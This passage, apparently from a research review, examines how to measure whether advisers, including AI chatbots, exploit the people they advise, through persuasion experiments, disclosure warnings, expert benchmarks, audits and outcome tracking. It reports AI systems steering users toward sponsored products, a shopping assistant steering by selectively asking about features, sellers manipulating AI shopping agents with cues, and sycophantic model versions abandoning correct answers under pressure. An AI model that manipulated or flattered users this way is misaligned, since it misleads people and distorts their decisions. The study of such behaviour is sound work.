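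These results limit what the argument from equal pull can show. If an adviser can persuade people of right and wrong answers equally well, being convinced by it is no evidence of being right, but that doesn't show that everyone it convinced was exploited. Someone whom Claude talked into a right answer is better off, even if the same technique could have talked her into a wrong one. The harm occurs when the adviser's goal conflicts with the person's aims, and researchers need a ground truth or a dominated option to identify those cases.

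Truth had an advantage in the experiment with only true claims, which suggests that the equal pull in the other two experiments depended partly on the freedom to lie. Averages can also hide a difference in how many people moved a lot. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it.

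#### Donations and fading effects

Influence on a donation is particularly hard to classify because there is no correct amount to give. In the 2026 study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. After talking to an AI system whose goal was to get them to donate, they gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had discussed something unrelated. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence. Many donors may have been glad that someone persuaded them. Every persuader had the same goal, so the experiment measures their influence but can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of learning about the charity.

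When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Immediate results therefore overstate the lasting effect of such advice on people's views. But a short-lived effect is enough to exploit someone who is about to sign a contract or make a payment.

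### Warnings about the adviser

If people are misled because they don't know what the adviser wants, telling them should help. The results so far are mixed.

In the book experiment, 61.2 percent of readers chose a sponsored book without a warning or labels, and 55.5 percent did with them. The difference was not statistically significant. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even with the labels, readers chose sponsored books far more often than the roughly 20 percent expected by chance. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which could make a labelled book more appealing.

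In the fund experiment, investors who knew that the bank stood to gain from their choice followed its chatbot as closely as others followed the neutral one. The disclosure gave them a reason to be suspicious of everything the chatbot said, but it didn't identify which fund would earn the bank its bonus. They could have ignored the chatbot and done the arithmetic themselves, but many people consult an adviser to avoid that work.

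A more pointed warning did reduce persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among participants who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

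A vaguer message, which mentioned bias in general and said that developers try to correct it, weakened persuasion significantly less. Stating the direction of the bias may matter because it tells people which claims to doubt. But party loyalty may also explain the result, so a warning that a chatbot earns commission might not make people as resistant.

The advice here was sound, so the warning made people worse informed. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only truthful persuasion, so their experiment can't show whether the warning would have reduced the effect of false arguments even more. A warning improves judgment only if it makes people discount bad advice more than good advice. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning both the warning and the adviser's goal.

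Suppose a warning cut the neutral chatbot's influence in the fund experiment by 28 percent, whichever fund it promoted. When the chatbot promoted the dominated fund, about 43 percent of investors would choose the better fund instead of 34 percent. When it promoted the better fund, the share choosing it would drop from 87 to about 81 percent. The warning would help investors overall only if the chatbot promoted the dominated fund at least 45 percent of the time.

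A label that named the fund that paid the bank could work better than this. Investors could check the fees when the chatbot recommended that fund and ignore the label when it recommended the other. Greubel and colleagues did not test such a label, and it might not work, since most readers in the book experiment chose a sponsored book even though they could see exactly which books were sponsored.

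## Informed choosers, audits of advisers and later outcomes

In the fund experiment, anyone who did the arithmetic could identify the better fund. Arithmetic can't settle most real purchases, but researchers can look at what people who know a product well buy for themselves. If other customers want the same things but choose differently, some of them are probably making a mistake. Comparing their choices with the experts' can therefore reveal mistakes that ordinary customers make however the options are presented.

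### What pharmacists buy for a headache

In 2013, CVS, a large American pharmacy chain, charged $6.29 on its website for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own. The two products have the same dose, directions and active ingredient. People who pay three times as much for Bayer may have been misled by advertising, or they may benefit from the familiar name. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing ordinary shoppers with experts.

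The data came from American households that scanned their shopping at home between 2004 and 2011. The same households answered survey questions about their occupations and the active ingredients of five well-known headache brands. The average respondent got 59 percent of the ingredients right, and pharmacists got 89 percent. National brands made up 26 percent of the average household's headache remedies, but only about 9 percent of pharmacists'.

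Pharmacists might also have different incomes or use different shops. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared purchases within the same chain, local market and quarter of the year, and adjusted for income and other household characteristics. Pharmacists and physicians still bought the store's own brand 15 percentage points more often than similar shoppers outside health care. Lawyers bought fewer store brands than nurses, although they have more schooling and earn more.

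Shoppers who could name all five ingredients bought store brands 19 percentage points more often than those who could name none. That gap may overstate the effect of knowledge, because people who want to save money may learn the ingredients by reading labels. Pharmacists, however, learn the ingredients for their work, whether or not they want to save money. Among shoppers who knew every ingredient and thought store brands were just as safe, occupation made little further difference, so knowledge probably explains most of the experts' preference for store brands.

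The benchmark can also suggest that customers are not making a mistake, since a brand that even chefs pay extra for may well be worth the money. Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average shopper. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2 percent on average.

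To put a price on a mistake, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a shopper buys the national brand if she thinks its extra value to her is at least as large as the price difference. If the experts are right about that value, the brand costs her:

loss = price difference − extra value according to informed choosers

Bayer costs $4.30 more than the CVS aspirin. Suppose a shopper believes Bayer is worth $5 more to her, but experts behave as if the familiar name were worth only $1. She buys it and loses $3.30.

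### Using experts to judge advice

Researchers can make the same comparison for customers who took advice if they add a group of experts who never met the adviser. In the warranty example, 69 percent of customers bought the warranty when the salesman advised them, and 40 percent bought it without advice. Suppose 25 percent of appliance engineers buy the same warranty in the same shop. If engineers want the same things as other customers, their choices provide an estimate of what those customers would do after a full and fair account of the facts.

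In log-odds, the engineers are at −1.1 and the unadvised customers at −0.4, so a fair account of the warranty would shift customers by −0.7. The salesman shifted them by +1.2, so 1.9 of his influence is unrelated to the warranty's merits. The engineers' choices also suggest that 15 in every 100 unadvised customers were buying a warranty they didn't need, which a comparison of advised and unadvised customers would not have shown.

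The comparison is valid only if the engineers and other buyers have similar aims, and they probably don't. Engineers can repair their own machines, so a warranty is worth less to them, and the comparison overstates other buyers' mistakes. Bronnenberg and colleagues faced a similar problem because pharmacists may get free samples or discounts at work, but they found that health workers' preference for store brands persisted among those not currently employed. They also argue that any remaining difference in taste would probably lead the comparison to understate other people's mistakes, since physicians are likely to care at least as much as anyone about the quality of their medicine.

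A placebo effect would be harder to deal with. If believing in Bayer makes it relieve more pain, an uninformed shopper gets extra relief for her $4.30 that a pharmacist can't get, and informing her would take that relief away.

It is more plausible that informed choosers share other people's aims when choosing aspirin than in most decisions on which people want advice. A fund manager's choice of pension reflects his age, salary and savings as well as his knowledge. For a quarrel between friends, it is hard to say who the experts would be.

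The benchmark also fails if someone has steered the experts. If pharmacists had believed the same advertising as their customers, both groups would have bought the same brands, and comparing them would not have revealed the advertising's effect. AI systems used in place of experts have the same weakness. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) reports 113,472 trials on seven models and finds that sellers can steer AI shopping agents with badges, endorsements and wording. When each cue's influence was expressed as an equivalent difference in price, cues that had looked equally strong between products of equal price differed widely.

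Knowledge seems to protect people better against the influence of brand names than against the influence of advisers. In the diagnostic trials, physicians often gave up correct answers when an AI system disagreed with them. Experts who have just consulted an adviser are therefore a poor benchmark for judging it.

### Sending trained clients to financial advisers

Researchers can also study advisers directly through audits, in which trained people pose as ordinary customers, follow a script and record the advice. Because the researchers wrote the script, they know what each customer supposedly wants and which mistake she appears to be making.

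In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained clients with different portfolios to financial advisers. Some clients had been chasing returns, which means buying whatever has recently gone up. This mistake suits an adviser who earns money from trading and fees. Other portfolios, such as a large holding in the client's employer or index funds with very low fees, suited the adviser less. Index funds follow the market, so a client who already holds a good mix of them has little reason to pay for anything else.

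The advisers failed to correct clients' biases and often reinforced those that served the advisers' own financial interest. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds, where a manager picks the investments for a higher fee. They did this even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

The last client's case is the most telling because she had no mistake to correct, and advisers who wanted only to help could have told her to change nothing. An invariance test could easily have missed this.

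The audit's findings are consistent with the fund experiment, in which professionals who stood to earn a bonus steered many investors into the dominated fund. Mullainathan and colleagues add that advisers steer clients this way in their own offices, with nobody telling them what to promote. But they did not randomly assign the advisers' pay, and some advisers may believe in active funds and would recommend them without a commission. The trained clients also had no intention of following the advice, so the audit can't show how many real clients would have.

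Schoar has said that she became interested in the subject because many advisers earn their income from client fees. She also worried that honest advisers might struggle to compete for poorly informed customers against rivals who exaggerate. If so, customers can't rely on competition to remove bad advisers.

Trained clients can also test for unequal treatment. In *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2020) audited securities firms and financial planners to study whether women get worse advice than men. In any such audit, researchers can look for recommendations that would be bad for every client, such as putting all their savings into one company's shares.

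### Auditing AI advisers

An AI adviser is easier to audit because a researcher can send it the same script hundreds of times, but it is harder to be sure that the script reaches the system customers use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots. They put each question three times to the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, to the versions developers access through an API (a connection for software), and to Google's AI Overviews.

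ChatGPT used first-person wording for a preference, such as "my pick", in 79 percent of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7 percent and AI Overviews in 2 percent. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. For 27 to 40 percent of questions, depending on the system, only one or two of the three answers called any product the best. An auditor who asks a question once in each of two wordings could easily mistake this random variation for a framing effect.

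The public and developer versions also cited largely different sources. When the researchers sent the same question to both versions of ChatGPT moments apart, an average of 12.0 percent of the websites cited by either version appeared in both answers. For Gemini the figure was 14.8 percent. Many laboratory studies build their advisers with the developer versions, so their results may not describe the advice the public receives.

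Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not judge whether the recommended products were good. They also used the public chatbots without logging in and started afresh each time, so the chatbots could not use earlier conversations to flatter a user. The need for such audits is growing. OpenAI expanded advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. At the end of that month, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under rules that require independent audits and give researchers access to data.

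#### Correcting or reinforcing investors' mistakes

Audits of AI investment advice find different faults. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) concludes that language models reinforce investment biases and make private investors' portfolios riskier. According to CFA Institute (2026), AI advice can put too much money into dominant sectors and popular assets. But King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models in a later study were more cautious than professional advisers. This caution did little to reduce long-term volatility and could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested. However, fees cancelled much of the human advisers' advantage.

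A model that recommends too many famous companies or invests too cautiously can lose people money, but a loss alone doesn't establish exploitation. Recommending famous companies may exploit a client's attraction to familiar names. Excessive caution could be just an error, unless it exploits a client's fear of losses.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2019 study by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi of robo-advisers, an older kind of automated adviser that builds portfolios by fixed rules. The robo-advisers reduced trend chasing and the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. The human advisers in the 2012 audit, by contrast, had encouraged clients to chase returns. A language model that expects recent trends to continue could bring trend chasing back.

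#### What the adviser knows about the client

An audit can also check whether advice fits the client. *One Size Fits None* describes a test of GPT-4o on 1,000 invented client profiles. The model relied on simple rules of thumb. With extra tools, it recommended better-diversified portfolios, but they were more alike across clients. An adviser who recommends much the same portfolio to everyone will do well on an invariance test, even if the portfolio suits few of them.

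The difficulty comes partly from clients, who don't describe themselves consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a national American panel in which 41 percent of households gave a different answer to a question about risk two years later. AI advisers base their recommendations largely on that answer. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable made some of them steadier, but they then recommended putting 22 percent in stocks, rather than 4 percent, to clients who wanted no risk. Asking one follow-up question worked much better. In a scripted test where the client then corrected the original answer, the follow-up reduced the swing caused by that answer from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9.

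An adviser can steer people by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows how, using a simulated shopping assistant. Suppose a sponsored laptop has an excellent screen and a poor battery. The assistant asks the customer how much she cares about the screen and never mentions the battery. She answers truthfully, and a recommender with no information about the sponsorship picks the sponsored laptop based on her answers. An auditor who compared the recommendation only with her answers would find nothing wrong, but a trained client scripted to care most about battery life would expose the problem.

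As *AI Financial Advice* (2026) points out, the advice people get depends on the questions they ask, and many studies of AI financial advice use clients or scenarios that the researchers invented. A well-written script in such a study may get better advice than a vague question from someone who doesn't know what to ask.

### Waiting to see what happens

An audit records the advice people receive, but the harm comes later, when they lose money or reverse or regret a decision. These outcomes matter more to people than their answers in an experiment, but they are harder to trace to an adviser.

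Tracking people from advice to purchase is already difficult. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among people who had not visited the store in the past week, visits to the recommended product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. Many of these shoppers reached the store through a search engine, so the store's own records would show the search but not the assistant. Both researchers work for the company Scrunch AI.

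This looks far weaker than the influence in Salvi and colleagues' study, where most readers chose a sponsored book after talking to a persuasive chatbot. But those readers had to pick a book, while many people who ask an assistant about products don't buy anything that day. Iannelli and Ai propose judging assistants by the share of answers that lead to a visit to the recommended product. That share measures influence, so an assistant that exploits its users would also score well.

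#### Losses, reversals and regret

Some losses take decades to become obvious. Of the two pension funds described earlier, one charges 0.1 percent a year and the other 1 percent. A saver in the more expensive fund is less than 1 percent worse off after one year but 24 percent worse off after 30 years, however the market performs. A researcher can calculate this loss in advance because the funds differ only in their fees.

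When investments differ in other ways, luck makes the harm from bad advice hard to detect. Suppose bad advice costs clients 1 percentage point of return a year, and each client's return typically differs from the average by 20 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss within a year, a researcher would need about 6,300 clients with the adviser and as many without.

Luck also makes regret hard to interpret. Suppose a warranty costs £60, and one machine in twenty will need a £300 repair that the warranty covers. The average buyer gets £15 of repairs for her £60. Five buyers in every hundred save £240 each and will probably recommend the salesman to their friends. The other 95 never make a claim, but that would also be true if the warranty cost a reasonable £10. A buyer who never makes a claim therefore can't tell from that whether she overpaid.

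People also need to discover a mistake before they can regret or reverse it. The readers in the book experiment could choose again after learning which books were sponsored, but a bank's customers may never find out which fund earned it a bonus. A broker who reassures his clients whenever they have doubts will lose few of them. A low cancellation rate could therefore mean that people got good advice, or that the adviser is still persuading them.

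#### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

Even when clients clearly lose out, the adviser may not have caused the loss. A researcher has to estimate how the same people would have fared without the adviser, and people who seek advice often differ from those who don't. Customers of a debt adviser may miss more payments than other people because they were already in trouble when they called. Overconfident investors may choose a broker who praises them, and would have traded too much with any broker.

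Randomly offering access to the adviser solves much of this problem. Suppose a bank offers an AI adviser to half its customers, chosen at random. Forty percent of them use it, while 10 percent of the others find it on their own. Average fees over the next year are £112 in the first group and £100 in the second. If the offer raised fees only by getting more people to use the adviser, and put nobody off using it, the effect on each person it persuaded to use the adviser is:

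(£112 − £100) / (0.40 − 0.10) = £40

Comparing users with non-users directly would give a less reliable answer, because customers chose whether to use the adviser.

If the bank wants everyone to have the adviser eventually, it can introduce the adviser region by region in random order. Suppose average fees rise from £100 to £118 in regions with the adviser and from £100 to £106 in regions still waiting for it. The adviser then accounts for about £12 of the £18 increase. If the bank starts with its richest regions, the comparison is less trustworthy, because fees there might have risen faster anyway. Once every region has the adviser, no comparison group is left, so harm that takes years to appear could go unnoticed.

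Both designs measure the adviser's overall effect. Higher fees might pay for something customers want, and an adviser that helps people on average can still exploit some of them. The bank could learn more by also randomising when the adviser starts to earn commission in each region. If customers move into expensive funds soon after that date, with no other change in the advice or the funds, the commission is the likely cause. This would randomly assign the adviser's goals outside the laboratory, and researchers could follow the effects for as long as some regions remain commission-free.

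### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

Satisfaction is a tempting substitute for later outcomes because users can rate an adviser immediately. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) examined how well ratings track reliability. They compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with different instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. One version was told to be mildly sycophantic, another to be strongly sycophantic, and a standard version had no special instructions.

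The researchers first tested each version on general-knowledge questions with no user pressure. They then tested it on a different set of questions, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Standard | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

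The two columns use different questions, so figures can be compared only within a column. The four versions had about the same level of knowledge but differed greatly in how readily they abandoned a right answer.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the standard one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The standard and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly on any of these ratings, although their accuracy under pressure differed by 51 points.

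In a second experiment, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. But when another AI system graded the final emails, their quality did not differ significantly between versions.

These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants discussed opinions and emails, while the accuracy scores came from separate tests, so participants never rated the answers that the sycophantic versions got wrong. The instructions also changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement. If so, a more tactful version could be both accurate and popular.

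The low ratings fit the earlier conspiracy experiment, where trust in AI rose more when the model argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. The results on confidence fit less well with those of Rathje and colleagues, who found that sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their political views. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in average confidence between the four versions, although confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the standard one. Their experiment had only about 50 people per version, and the standard version was already fairly sycophantic, which would make any extra effect of sycophancy harder to detect.

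People may be unable to recognise better advice even when it improves their decisions. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better investment decisions with an AI adviser that took account of their preferences than with one that didn't, but they couldn't tell which adviser was better. Customer ratings would therefore have given a firm no reason to choose the more helpful adviser.
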